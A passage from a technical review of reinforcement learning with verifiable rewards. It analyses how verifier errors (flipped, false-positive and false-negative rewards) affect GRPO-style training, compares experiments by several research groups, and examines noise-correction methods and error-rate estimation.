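|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2% | 100% | 100% |
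| 0.1 | 53.1% | 57% | 91% and 106% |
| 0.3 | 28.7% | 14% | 61% and 83% |
| 0.5 | 21.1% | 0% | – |

Majority voting, which needs no verifier, scored 45.5%. A verifier that flips 30% of its verdicts is therefore worse than no verifier for selecting answers, although a model can still learn from it.

Hou's explanation is that training averages over many verdicts, while selection depends on the top-ranked answer. With pass/fail verdicts, every passing answer ties for the top. If selection breaks ties at random, its accuracy is roughly the share of passing answers that are correct, (1 − e)p/q. For a question that the model solves in 10% of attempts, a 10% flip rate lowers this share to 50%, and drawing more answers does not raise it. With correct verdicts, selection succeeds if at least one of the 32 answers is correct, which has a 97% chance of happening.

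False passes do less harm in training than in selection because they fall on different wrong answers each time, and the average update still makes a wrong answer less likely. A training run that has fallen behind can also continue, whereas a wrong selection is final. The comparison therefore depends on when training stops, and flips would probably have looked more harmful to training if it had stopped earlier.

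### Flips shared by a whole group

Plesner and colleagues ran the most repeated experiment, with 37 training runs of Qwen3 8B. They used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each, and sampled 16 completions per prompt. They trained on 374 problems and evaluated on another 90. Each flip inverted all the test results in a group.

The next table averages two evaluations near step 260. The reward is the average share of tests passed, with a small penalty for answers that contain no code block.

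| Flip rate | Runs | Late reward | Difference from clean, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.890 | – | – |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 0.10 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
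| 0.50 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

Measured from the untrained model's score of 0.487, runs with 30% flips kept 95% of the clean gain, and runs with 40% flips kept 79%. But the average advantage at those flip rates is only 40% and 20% of its clean size. The clean runs' final scores were below their best, so they had stopped improving before training ended, which gave slower runs time to catch up.

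The intervals are wide compared with the differences. At 20% flips, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of nearly 3 points to a gain of nearly 2. At 50% flips, the four runs ended so far apart that the interval extends beyond any possible score. The intervals cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems.

Repetition probably helped, because each training problem came up about 33 times and the training program drew a new flip each time. If each problem had kept the same flip, repetition would have reinforced the errors. At a 30% flip rate, reversed groups outnumber correct ones on fewer than 1% of problems. That share rises to about 12% at a 40% flip rate and half at 50%, which may be part of the reason that reward falls so steeply above 30%.

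The rewards are also not strictly pass/fail. A program that passes two of three tests gets 2/3, and a flip turns this into 1/3. On the stricter measure of passing all three tests, the best scores averaged 81.4% with correct verdicts, 81.0% with 30% flips and 75.6% with 40% flips, over two runs per setting.

The penalty for answers without a code block is a more serious complication, because flips never affected it. The untrained model often ran out of tokens before finishing an answer, so it could improve just by learning to finish. This may explain why the runs with 50% flips reached an average best score of 0.599, although their average final score was below the untrained model's.

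There is less evidence for other models and tasks. For GLM4 9B, a model from another family, the final reward was 0.884 with correct verdicts and 0.895 with 10% whole-group flips. The Llama 3.1 8B results are harder to interpret because even the runs with correct verdicts fell from a best score of 0.658 to 0.505 by the end. Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, using an algorithm closely related to GRPO. The best scores were 0.600 with correct verdicts and 0.603 with 30% flips, compared with 0.540 for the untrained model, but each setting had only one run.

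### Independent flips cost more than shared ones

Plesner and colleagues also compared four ways of applying a 10% flip rate. A flip could invert the results of a whole group, of one test across the group, of all three tests for one completion, or of one test for one completion. The number of runs is in parentheses.

| What each flip inverts | Qwen3 8B, best | Qwen3 8B, final | GLM4 9B, best | GLM4 9B, final |
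|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 (4) | 0.884 | 0.905 (3) | 0.884 |
| Whole group | 0.891 (6) | 0.883 | 0.900 (3) | 0.895 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.893 (2) | 0.881 | 0.891 (1) | 0.869 |
| One completion | 0.864 (2) | 0.863 | 0.866 (1) | 0.835 |
| One test of one completion | 0.854 (2) | 0.852 | 0.875 (1) | 0.864 |

Flipping individual completions is closest to the symmetric noise that the earlier derivations assume. It lowered the best score by 3.6 points for Qwen and 3.9 for GLM, while whole-group flips lowered it by 0.9 and 0.5. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because most cells have only one or two runs, but the pattern is the same for both models.

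Groups in which every completion is correct plausibly explain this, since they become common as the model improves. Such a group produces no update when flips are shared, including when one test is flipped for the whole group. But when completions are flipped independently, 81% of all-correct groups of 16 produce an update. If only one completion is flipped, it gets an advantage of −3.75 and the other fifteen get 0.25 each.

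Flipping single tests does not help, although each error lowers a completion's reward by only a third. If one completion in a group of 16 scores 2/3 and the rest score 1, the standard deviation is also a third of what it would be if that completion scored 0, so dividing by it gives the same advantages of −3.75 and 0.25. About 99% of all-correct groups contain at least one such error.

### A sweep that cannot separate the two error types

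To compare false positives with false negatives, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with 25 combinations of FNR and FPR, each between 5% and 50%. Their program made two random decisions for each group. With probability FNR it failed everything that should pass, and with probability FPR it passed everything that should fail. For pass/fail rewards in a mixed group, there are four possible results:

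| Errors in the group | Probability | Verdicts | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − FNR)(1 − FPR) | unchanged | clean |
| False negatives only | FNR(1 − FPR) | all fail | zero |
| False positives only | (1 − FNR)FPR | all pass | zero |
| Both | FNR · FPR | all inverted | clean, with signs reversed |

Swapping the two rates leaves the first and last probabilities and the total probability of zero advantages unchanged. The model therefore receives the same distribution of advantages with an FNR of 50% and an FPR of 15% as with the rates reversed. Plesner and colleagues prove that the same holds for fractional rewards, and that the format penalty makes a negligible difference.

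Any difference between swapped settings must therefore come from chance. The best scores for that pair were 0.860 and 0.886, and this gap of 2.6 points is the largest among the ten swapped pairs. It shows roughly how much single runs can differ by chance. Gupta and Joshi list this work as advising practitioners to prioritize precision, the share of passed answers that are correct. The sweep does not support that advice, and Plesner and colleagues say so.

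The sweep suggests how much the format penalty may matter. With both rates at 50%, J is zero, yet the best score was 0.781. In half of the groups at this setting, all answers with code get the same reward, so the model can learn only to include code. If the model learned nothing else, formatting accounts for about 70% of the gain from 0.487 to 0.900. Based on the 50% whole-group runs, whose best scores averaged 0.599, the share would be closer to a quarter. In either case, some of the apparent resistance to flips comes from the format penalty, which the flips did not change.

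### Unequal error rates on programming problems

Rad and colleagues drew errors separately for each completion, so their experiment can distinguish the two error types. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, with groups of eight, no KL penalty and five runs per setting. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

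The predictions in the last column of the table below come from applying the formula for the average update in groups of eight to a prompt with p = 0.13.

| FPR | FNR | J | Accuracy after training | Share of clean gain kept | Share of average update kept, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | 73% | 61% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | 40% | 33% |
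| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | 23% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −158% | −8% |

When J is zero or more, the prediction ranks the settings correctly and is within 12 percentage points of each result. Some of this agreement must be luck, since real prompts have many different pass rates and a smaller update need not produce a proportionally smaller gain.

At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, by about 1.4 points, or eight validation problems. The two cases differ only modestly in their average update but a lot in their random error. Under the earlier 1/a² rule, a prompt with p = 0.13 needs 3.7 times as many groups as clean training if all the errors are false negatives, and 19 times as many if all are false positives.

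The late-training laws that Rad and colleagues cite in support predict the opposite order. With J = 0.3 and ηt = 100, the predicted share of wrong answers is 1.5% if all verifier errors are false negatives and 0.13% if all are false positives. The laws apply when a model is nearly always right, but these models still failed about 85% of the validation problems.

The collapse at J = −0.1 is far larger than predicted. The average push was in the wrong direction but only 8% as strong as in clean training, so it should have lowered accuracy by perhaps a point. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models write longer responses that exceed the token limit. The training program gives those responses a reward of zero, which would add false negatives and lower J further. The collapse may also be larger because breaking a program is easier than fixing one. A single bad habit, such as writing code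 that does not run, can make a model fail every problem.

### Other injected-noise studies and larger models

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on arithmetic problems that never repeat, so the models could not average out errors by repetition. They added random errors of one kind at a time, at rates of 20% and 50%. Clean training raised the reward from about 0.2 to 0.9 in 500 steps, which left plenty of room for noise to show an effect. Noise slowed training, but most runs ended close to the clean reward. Gupta and Joshi note one exception, OLMo3-7B with a 50% false negative rate, which ended lower. Two variants of the training algorithm, including Dr. GRPO, gave similar results.

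Results from other groups vary more. Gupta and Joshi summarize an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who used PPO and flipped rewards for whole questions. With 40% flips, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flips. *VIMPO* (2026), which introduces an alternative to GRPO, reports that 25% flips lowered both methods' accuracy on competition math, with a larger drop for GRPO. Shen and colleagues report that GRPO fails at 20% noise; the next section covers this result and their correction method. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the general claim of robustness, but Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement to a different kind of noise, in which wrong reference answers match the model's own mistakes.

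Some Qwen models improve even when the rewards carry no information. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. One proposed explanation is that the test problems were in the Qwen model's training data. A noisy run on such a model can look robust because the rewards hardly matter, so a run with uninformative rewards (J = 0) is a valuable control. Rad and colleagues included one, and it gained only 0.6 points.

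The injected-noise experiments described here all use models with at most 9 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi found that the trained models in their survey rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, and that 44 of the 46 studies that train a model use Qwen. It is an open question whether much larger models tolerate flips equally well.

### What the experiments show about symmetric flips

The table below sorts the results by J. The rows for Plesner and colleagues use best scores because they report no late averages for independent flips.

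| J | Noise | Experiment | Share of clean gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% flips, independent | Hou | 91% and 106% |
| 0.8 | 10% flips, independent | Plesner and colleagues | 91% (Qwen), 87% (GLM) |
| 0.8 | 10% flips, whole group | Plesner and colleagues | 98% (Qwen) |
| 0.7 | FPR 20%, FNR 10%, independent | Rad and colleagues | 73% |
| 0.4 | 30% flips, independent | Hou | 61% and 83% |
| 0.4 | 30% flips, whole group | Plesner and colleagues | 95% (Qwen) |
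| 0.2 | 40% flips, whole group | Plesner and colleagues | 80% (Qwen) |

Models improved in all of these settings, as the theory predicts for positive J. Independent flips at a rate of 10% reduced the gain by about a tenth or less in most runs, which is smaller than the expected reduction in the average update. But only seven of the runs in the table used independent symmetric flips, and most of the evidence that training tolerates flip rates of 30% and above comes from whole-group flips, which are easier to learn from.

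Much of the remaining disagreement may come from when each experiment stopped. Rad and colleagues stopped while accuracy was still rising, so slower runs were still well behind. Plesner and colleagues stopped after the clean runs had leveled off, which gave slower runs time to catch up. If a model is still improving when a fixed training budget runs out, the result will probably be closer to what Rad and colleagues found.

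To tell whether flips only delay training or also lower the final accuracy, the noisy runs would have to continue until they too leveled off. Plesner and colleagues continued some runs up to step 479. Including the later evaluations raised the average best score at 20% flips from 0.893 to 0.896, but left it at 0.880 for 30% flips and 0.817 for 40%. Longer training may therefore not recover all of the lost accuracy, although with 374 training problems the models may have run out of new things to learn.

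## Explicit noise correction: the algebra and the trials

Random errors shrink the average reward gap between correct and wrong completions by the factor J, so a training program that knows the error rates can try to undo the shrinkage. The standard method, linear correction, has no effect on GRPO's updates because normalization cancels it exactly. Two other methods do change the updates, one by replacing the divisor and the other by reweighting groups, and both have shown gains in small trials.

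### Linear correction

Linear correction replaces every observed pass with a value v₁ and every observed fail with a value v₀, chosen so that a completion's average reward equals its true reward. A correct completion passes with probability 1 − FNR and a wrong one with probability FPR, which gives two equations:

- correct: (1 − FNR)·v₁ + FNR·v₀ = 1
- wrong: FPR·v₁ + (1 − FPR)·v₀ = 0

The solution is v₁ = (1 − FPR)/J and v₀ = −FPR/J, or (r − FPR)/J. With a 10% flip rate, a pass becomes 1.125 and a fail becomes −0.125. The corrected reward then averages 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 for a correct completion and 0 for a wrong one.

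The correction comes from supervised learning. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derived it for classifiers trained on examples whose labels flip at random. The paper showed that symmetric flips leave the best decision rule unchanged, so a classifier should still predict "positive" when the true probability exceeds one half. Unequal error rates move this threshold. If 30% of negative examples are labeled positive and all positive examples are labeled correctly, the best rule for the noisy labels predicts "positive" when the true probability exceeds 0.29. A classifier therefore needs the correction when the rates differ. GRPO has no fixed threshold because it compares completions with one another.

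In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) extended the correction to reinforcement learning. They proved that Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action, still converges to the best policy when it uses corrected rewards. However, the correction increases the variance of the rewards. For two reward levels, their upper bound on the number of samples grows as 1/J², so it is 1.6 times the noise-free bound with 10% flips and 6.3 times with 30%.

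Their largest gains came from PPO on five Atari games, where correction raised average scores by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. These gains may not carry over to language models. A game gives rewards at every step, so errors that add a constant to each reward can reward the agent for prolonging the game, and the correction removes this incentive. In GRPO, each completion gets only one reward, and subtracting the group mean already removes any constant.

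### Why GRPO cancels the correction

Linear correction multiplies every realized reward in a group by 1/J and subtracts FPR/J. Normalization cancels this change, as shown earlier. Suppose three of eight completions pass and the flip rate is 10%. The corrected rewards are 1.125 and −0.125, with a mean of 0.344 and a standard deviation of 0.605. The advantage of a passing completion is (1.125 − 0.344)/0.605 = 1.29, the same as without the correction.

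The same cancellation occurs when error rates are unequal, when they differ from prompt to prompt, and even when the estimates are badly wrong, provided the estimated J is positive. A negative estimate reverses every advantage, which would be the right response to a verifier worse than chance. Because of the cancellation, El Mansouri and colleagues conclude that GRPO needs more than linear correction.

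In some implementations, normalization doesn't completely cancel the correction. The correction scales up the rewards, so the tiny constant in GRPO's denominator matters slightly less. If the program adds a format bonus to the verifier's reward before normalizing, correcting only the verifier's part makes the bonus relatively smaller. The correction also has an effect if it uses different error rates for different completions in the same group.

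### A change of scale in Dr. GRPO

Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the factor 1/J remains. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the average reward gradient then equals the clean one. But the random error grows by the same factor, so averaging it out takes as many samples as it would without the correction.

With a KL penalty, the corrected gradient is

(1/J)·g_reward − β·g_KL = (1/J)·(g_reward − βJ·g_KL),

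where g_reward is the uncorrected reward gradient and g_KL the gradient of the penalty. Under plain gradient descent, correcting the rewards is therefore the same as dividing the learning rate by J and multiplying β by J. This holds for every single update, whatever errors the verifier happened to make. Adam removes the overall factor of 1/J, which leaves only the weaker KL penalty. Anyone who already tunes the learning rate and β can reach the same settings without measuring an error rate.

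The case for correcting Dr. GRPO is stronger when error rates differ between prompts. Dividing each prompt's rewards by its own J restores their relative weights, which no single learning rate can do.

### Dividing by the clean standard deviation

For GRPO itself, El Mansouri and colleagues keep the linear correction and replace the divisor. They estimate the standard deviation that the group's rewards would have with correct verdicts:

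1. Apply the linear correction to every reward in the group.
2. Compute the sample variance of the corrected rewards and their mean, r̄, which estimates the pass rate.
3. Subtract the variance that the errors add:

 Z = variance − r̄ · FNR(1 − FNR)/J² − (1 − r̄) · FPR(1 − FPR)/J²

4. Divide the centered, corrected rewards by √Z.

Under symmetric noise, the amount to subtract is e(1 − e)/J², or 0.14 with 10% flips. In a very large group, Z equals p(1 − p), and the method multiplies GRPO's usual advantages by 1/a, which exactly cancels the attenuation factor.

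In small groups the cancellation is approximate. For the group of eight with two correct completions and 10% flips, the expected advantages are 1.04 times their clean values, compared with 0.78 times under ordinary GRPO. They also keep the right signs, because √Z depends only on the number of passes and the earlier pair argument applies to any such divisor.

The new divisor enlarges the errors along with the average. When all eight completions in a group are wrong and the verifier passes one, the false pass gets an advantage of 4.68 instead of 2.47 (both computed with G − 1 in the variance).

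A more serious problem is that Z can be negative, in which case El Mansouri and colleagues replace it with a small positive floor, ε. One of their verifiers has an FPR of 21.6% and an FNR of 32.4%, so even a model that was always right would pass only 68% of the time. If four of five completions pass, the observed share is higher than any true pass rate would produce on average, and Z comes out at −0.15. Each pass then gets an advantage of 0.43/√ε. That is 4.3 if ε is 0.01, but 430 if ε is one millionth, and a single group would then dominate the batch. With independent errors and a true pass rate of 75%, about 22% of groups of five would have exactly four passes. The method's behavior therefore depends heavily on ε, which their algorithm specifies only as a positive number.

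### Trials of the new divisor

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K with groups of five. In one comparison they injected errors into correct verdicts, with an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%. In the others, the verdicts came from a learned reward model, with positive scores counted as passes. The model trained on correct verdicts reached 78.38%.

| Source of errors | Uncorrected | Linear correction only | New divisor |
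|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 75.73% | 75.44% | 77.88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B reward model | 76.47% | 72.82% | 79.12% |
| AceMath 7B reward model | 72.37% | 73.13% | 75.18% |

The two middle columns should match. Linear correction cancels in GRPO, so the uncorrected and linear-only runs use the same algorithm, apart from the tiny constant in the denominator. But their results differ by 0.29, 3.65 and 0.76 points. Ordinary variation between runs is a more likely explanation than any effect of the correction. Although the random seeds were fixed, a tiny rounding difference can change one sampled token and make two runs diverge. El Mansouri and colleagues take the 3.65-point drop as confirmation that correcting the mean alone does harm, but their own invariance result implies that it has no effect.

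Training with the new divisor beat uncorrected training by 2.15, 2.65 and 2.81 points. The consistent direction is encouraging, but each gain is smaller than the largest gap between two runs of effectively the same algorithm. Repeating each setting with several seeds would show whether the gains are real.

### Trials with Dr. GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues ran many more comparisons with Dr. GRPO, where the correction only changes the scale of the rewards. These are the GSM8K results with injected errors. With correct verdicts, the Qwen model reached 74.33% and Llama-3.2-1B 65.69%.

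| FPR and FNR | Factor 1/J | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 1.25 | 71.11% | 71.78% | 60.11% | 70.55% |
| 10% and 20% | 1.43 | 69.40% | 71.17% | 59.84% | 71.04% |
| 20% and 30% | 2.0 | 65.92% | 70.58% | 52.99% | 68.51% |
| 30% and 40% | 3.3 | 62.21% | 68.31% | 50.18% | 54.66% |
| 40% and 50% | 10 | 48.38% | 56.34% | 34.98% | 38.53% |

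Correction also helped in six comparisons on harder math problems, in four that used learned reward models (by 2.3 to 6.7 points), and in two on programming problems (by 1.5 and 0.1 points). It helped in all 22 comparisons, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

But a larger reward scale could help for reasons unrelated to errors. In three settings, the corrected Llama runs beat the run with correct verdicts, by as much as 5.4 points. Recovering the clean average gradient cannot explain that gain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. Another possibility is that the shared training settings were poor for Llama and the correction happened to improve them.

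Their configuration makes this easy to test. All runs used AdamW with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a β of 0.01 and a gradient norm limit of 1.0. For J = 0.7, an uncorrected run with a β of 0.007 and a gradient norm limit of 0.7 would make the same updates as the corrected run, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in Adam, and so would reproduce the gain without any reference to verifier errors. El Mansouri and colleagues do not report baselines with retuned settings. They also do not report a clean run with the same changes, which would show whether 65.69% is the ceiling.

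The 11-point jump in accuracy, from 59.84% to 71.04%, is surprisingly large for so small a change in settings. Probably either some of it came from variation between runs or Llama was unusually sensitive to the settings.

A shorter experiment fits the view that corrected runs simply move faster. After 50 steps with error rates of 30% and 40%, the correction raised Llama's accuracy from 48.52% to 56.18% under PPO's usual clipping limits. Under much tighter limits, which restrict how far one batch can move the model, the correction lowered accuracy from 34.36% to 33.13%.

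### Backward and forward corrections

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections for GRPO training. The backward correction converts the observed reward into an unbiased estimate of the true reward, and for pass/fail verdicts it is the linear correction above. The forward correction reweights each completion's contribution to the gradient so that the average update points in the direction it would have without noise. It requires only the FNR.

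It may seem odd that one error rate is enough. Suppose each pass has a weight of FNR and each fail a weight of −(1 − FNR). The average weights are

- correct: (1 − FNR)·FNR − FNR·(1 − FNR) = 0
- wrong: FPR·FNR − (1 − FPR)(1 − FNR) = −J

The average update gives correct completions no direct push and lowers the probability of wrong ones with strength J. This makes correct completions more probable, so the update equals J·∇p, which points in the same direction as the noise-free update whatever the FPR is.

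These weights are the observed reward minus the constant 1 − FNR. Subtracting any other constant would give the same average update, because a constant shift in the weights averages out over completions. The FNR therefore affects only the variance of the update. If the verifier never passes wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones, then at p = 0.05 a fail has a weight of −0.80, compared with −0.04 when subtracting the group mean. The mean square of the weights is 16 times as large as with the group mean.

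The effect of either correction depends on where it is applied. Applied before GRPO's normalization, both only rescale and shift the rewards, and the normalization removes their effect. Applied after the normalization or in place of it, they change the updates. Cai and colleagues report that both corrections beat uncorrected training on math problems, and that the forward correction converges faster and stays stable under heavier noise. If the error rates were constant within each group, these gains must have come from a correction applied outside the normalization, from other changes to the training program, or from variation between runs.

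The forward correction's stability plausibly comes from its small weights. With error rates of 40% and 50%, those weights are 0.5 and −0.5, whereas the backward correction turns a pass into 6 and a fail into −4.

An independent test was less favorable. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tried the forward correction, with the true error rates, on math problems where half the reference answers were wrong. Neither the correction nor any of four other modifications of GRPO beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct references. When a reference answer is wrong, every correct completion of that prompt fails, so a single pair of error rates for the whole dataset doesn't fit either the prompts with correct references or those with wrong ones.

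A correction can have more effect outside GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies one to PPO, where a vision model judges whether an agent has completed its task on a computer. PPO has no group normalization to cancel the factor 1/J, but many PPO implementations normalize advantages across the whole batch, which also cancels it if all tasks share the same error rates.

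### Giving unbalanced groups less weight

Shen and colleagues' method, Stable GRPO (S-GRPO), multiplies each group's advantages by an estimate of the attenuation factor a. This is nearly the opposite of the approach taken by El Mansouri and colleagues, whose new divisor in effect multiplies the advantages by 1/a. As derived earlier, multiplying by a minimizes the expected squared error of the advantages but shrinks their average further.

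To find the weight, S-GRPO treats the observed share of passes in a group, k/G, as the observed pass rate q and solves for the true pass rate:

t = (k/G − e)/(1 − 2e),

limited to values between 0 and 1. The weight is the attenuation factor at p = t. If the observed share is at or below the assumed flip rate e, then t is zero, and the group has no influence at all.

The next table shows how three methods reweight groups of eight, compared with ordinary GRPO. The weight of a group with four passes is set to 1, since the overall scale doesn't affect Adam's updates.

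| Passes out of 8 | New divisor, e = 0.10 | New divisor, e = 0.15 | S-GRPO, e = 0.10 | S-GRPO, e = 0.15 | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 1.56 | set by the floor ε | 0.53 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 2 or 6 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 3 or 5 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At an assumed flip rate of 15%, S-GRPO discards a group in which only one response passes, while the new divisor may give that group more weight than any other. Each method outperformed plain GRPO in its inventors' trials, but those trials used different tasks and models. Either the right weighting depends strongly on the setting, or the trials are too small to show which weighting is better.

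Discarding groups with a single pass goes too far if the flips are independent. At p = 0.05 with 15% flips, only 23% of lone passes are correct completions, but under 1% of the fails in the same groups are, so the verdicts still carry a good deal of information. S-GRPO gives these groups zero weight because it treats the share of passes among eight completions as the exact pass rate.

Shen and colleagues trained three models on 8,500 of the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. They injected no errors in their main comparison, since they wanted to reduce the influence of correct answers with flawed reasoning. The scores are averages over four math benchmarks:

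| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 46.3% | 47.3% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.5% | 53.5% | 56.0% |

Shen and colleagues averaged the three best checkpoints of each run, and their error margins measure the spread among those checkpoints, not how much repeated runs would differ. The Dr. GRPO scores for the Llama model and the larger Qwen model come from an earlier publication. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they assumed a 10% flip rate. The table of weights above shows that at this rate S-GRPO treats most groups much as Dr. GRPO does, so its 2.5-point advantage over Dr. GRPO is hard to attribute to the weights alone.

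The flip rate was also tuned for accuracy. The best value was 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 15% for the smaller Qwen model. The tuned rate need not match how often either model reaches a right answer by faulty reasoning.

### Does plain GRPO fail at 20% flips?

The strongest claim for S-GRPO comes from a separate experiment with injected flips. With 10% flips, plain GRPO learned more slowly than S-GRPO. With 20%, plain GRPO made no meaningful progress in 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept improving.

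Most other evidence suggests that training tolerates more noise. With the same kind of noise and the same group size, Hou's runs with 30% of rewards flipped kept more than half of the gain from clean rewards. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found large gains with 40% flipped.

Much of the difference may come from how much the models could learn in the time available. The Qwen model that Lv and colleagues trained had about 70 points to gain on MATH-500, so even slow learning was easy to see. In Shen and colleagues' runs without injected flips, plain GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average by only two or three points in the first 100 steps. Under the earlier 1/a² rule, 100 steps with 20% flips produce about as much progress as 36 clean steps for prompts with p = 0.5 and 17 for prompts with p = 0.1. Progress that slow could easily be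 mistaken for ordinary fluctuations in accuracy.

The choice of problems also matters because flips do more damage on hard prompts, and Shen and colleagues left out the easier MATH problems. With 20% flips, 83% of all-wrong groups of eight produce an update. The verifier passes exactly one answer in 34% of all-wrong groups, and S-GRPO ignores these groups if it assumes a flip rate of at least 12.5%. The verifier passes two or more answers in another 50%, so discarding groups with a single pass removes only part of the problem.

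Lv and colleagues also flipped the rewards of whole questions, and this noise is easier to learn from than independent flips. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues that random flips of any kind are a poor model of rule-based verifiers because those verifiers are deterministic.

These results make a general breakdown at 20% flips unlikely. Still, more compute alone does not close plain GRPO's accuracy gap. Larger groups average out random errors but do not remove the attenuation. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* injected false positives and false negatives while training 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, and the gap remained even with many more completions per prompt.

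### Estimating the error rates

Corrections that use error rates need someone to measure them. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of GSM8K's training problems, about 1,494, and altered the numbers in half of the correct answers to make wrong ones. They then counted how often the reward model misjudged each half. They prove that the estimate of J has a relative error of at most δ with probability 1 − η if each half contains at least

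2·log(4/η) / (δ²J²)

answers. For a relative error of 10% with 95% confidence, this is about 1,400 of each kind at J = 0.8 and 22,000 at J = 0.2.

The formula covers the worst case. An ordinary confidence interval for symmetric flips needs about 110 correct and 110 wrong answers at J = 0.8, 1,000 of each at J = 0.4 and 4,600 of each at J = 0.2. Poor verifiers need the correction more than good ones, but they also take far more labels to measure. Hard prompts increase the number of labels further. If only 5% of completions are correct, finding 110 correct ones means checking about 2,200.

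Choosing representative answers is harder than collecting enough of them. A reference solution with a changed number may look quite different from the mistakes a model makes, and those mistakes change during training. Checking fresh samples of the model's completions as training proceeds would address both problems, but someone would have to keep judging whether they are correct.

Wang and colleagues estimate the error rates without separate labels, by observing the reward for the same action many times and treating the combined result as the truth. This works poorly for language models, because a long completion seldom recurs and a deterministic verifier makes the same error each time. Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based verifier rejected, and estimate the FNR from the results. If the recheck is reliable, overturning the wrong rejections helps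 more than only estimating the FNR, because it corrects individual verdicts and raises J.

In Dr. GRPO, a wrong value of J only rescales the rewards. The new divisor, Z, is more sensitive to estimation errors. If the true flip rate is 10% and the estimate is 15%, Z becomes negative for every group of eight with a single pass.

### When a correction is worth the trouble

When error rates are constant within each prompt, linear correction is redundant in GRPO, so there is no need to measure the rates for it. In Dr. GRPO, if the rates are also the same on every prompt, tuning β and the learning rate has the same effect as the correction. The new divisor is worth testing if training depends on prompts with very high or very low pass rates, where attenuation is strongest, or if a KL penalty of fixed strength limits the model's improvement. Groups should then be large enough to keep Z well above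 zero.

Correction helps most when error rates differ in a way the program can detect. Suppose a checker never passes wrong answers but rejects 60% of correct answers written with a square root and 5% of those written as decimals. On a prompt that allows both forms, GRPO would favor decimals. Linear correction with separate rates gives a passing square-root answer a reward of 2.5 and a passing decimal 1.05, so correct answers in either form average 1. Normalization cannot cancel this correction, because it scales the two forms' rewards by different factors. Fixing how the checker handles square roots would be better still, because it would also remove the random error.

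No correction based on average rates can handle persuasive wrong answers like those in the earlier example. Moya and colleagues therefore add feedback from audits, which directly check whether some answers are correct. They prove that this makes accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely at the current stage of training, provided the audit signal outweighs the verifier's pull toward errors. In their experiments, which included a language model, auditing only some answers was enough to reduce accepted errors and increase correctness.

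## Training with real imperfect verifiers and wrong answer keys

Independent symmetric flips turn passes into fails and fails into passes at the same rate, do not depend on what the answer looks like, and are drawn anew each time. Real verifiers usually violate all three assumptions. Several groups have trained models on rewards from reward models, language model judges, rule-based checkers and faulty answer keys, then scored the trained models with a more reliable check.

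### Learned reward models

El Mansouri and colleagues measured the error rates of three reward models on correct and deliberately altered reference solutions. The last three columns show the attenuation factor these rates would produce in large groups if the rates were constant.

| Reward model | Task | FPR | FNR | J | a at p = 0.1 | a at p = 0.5 | a at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
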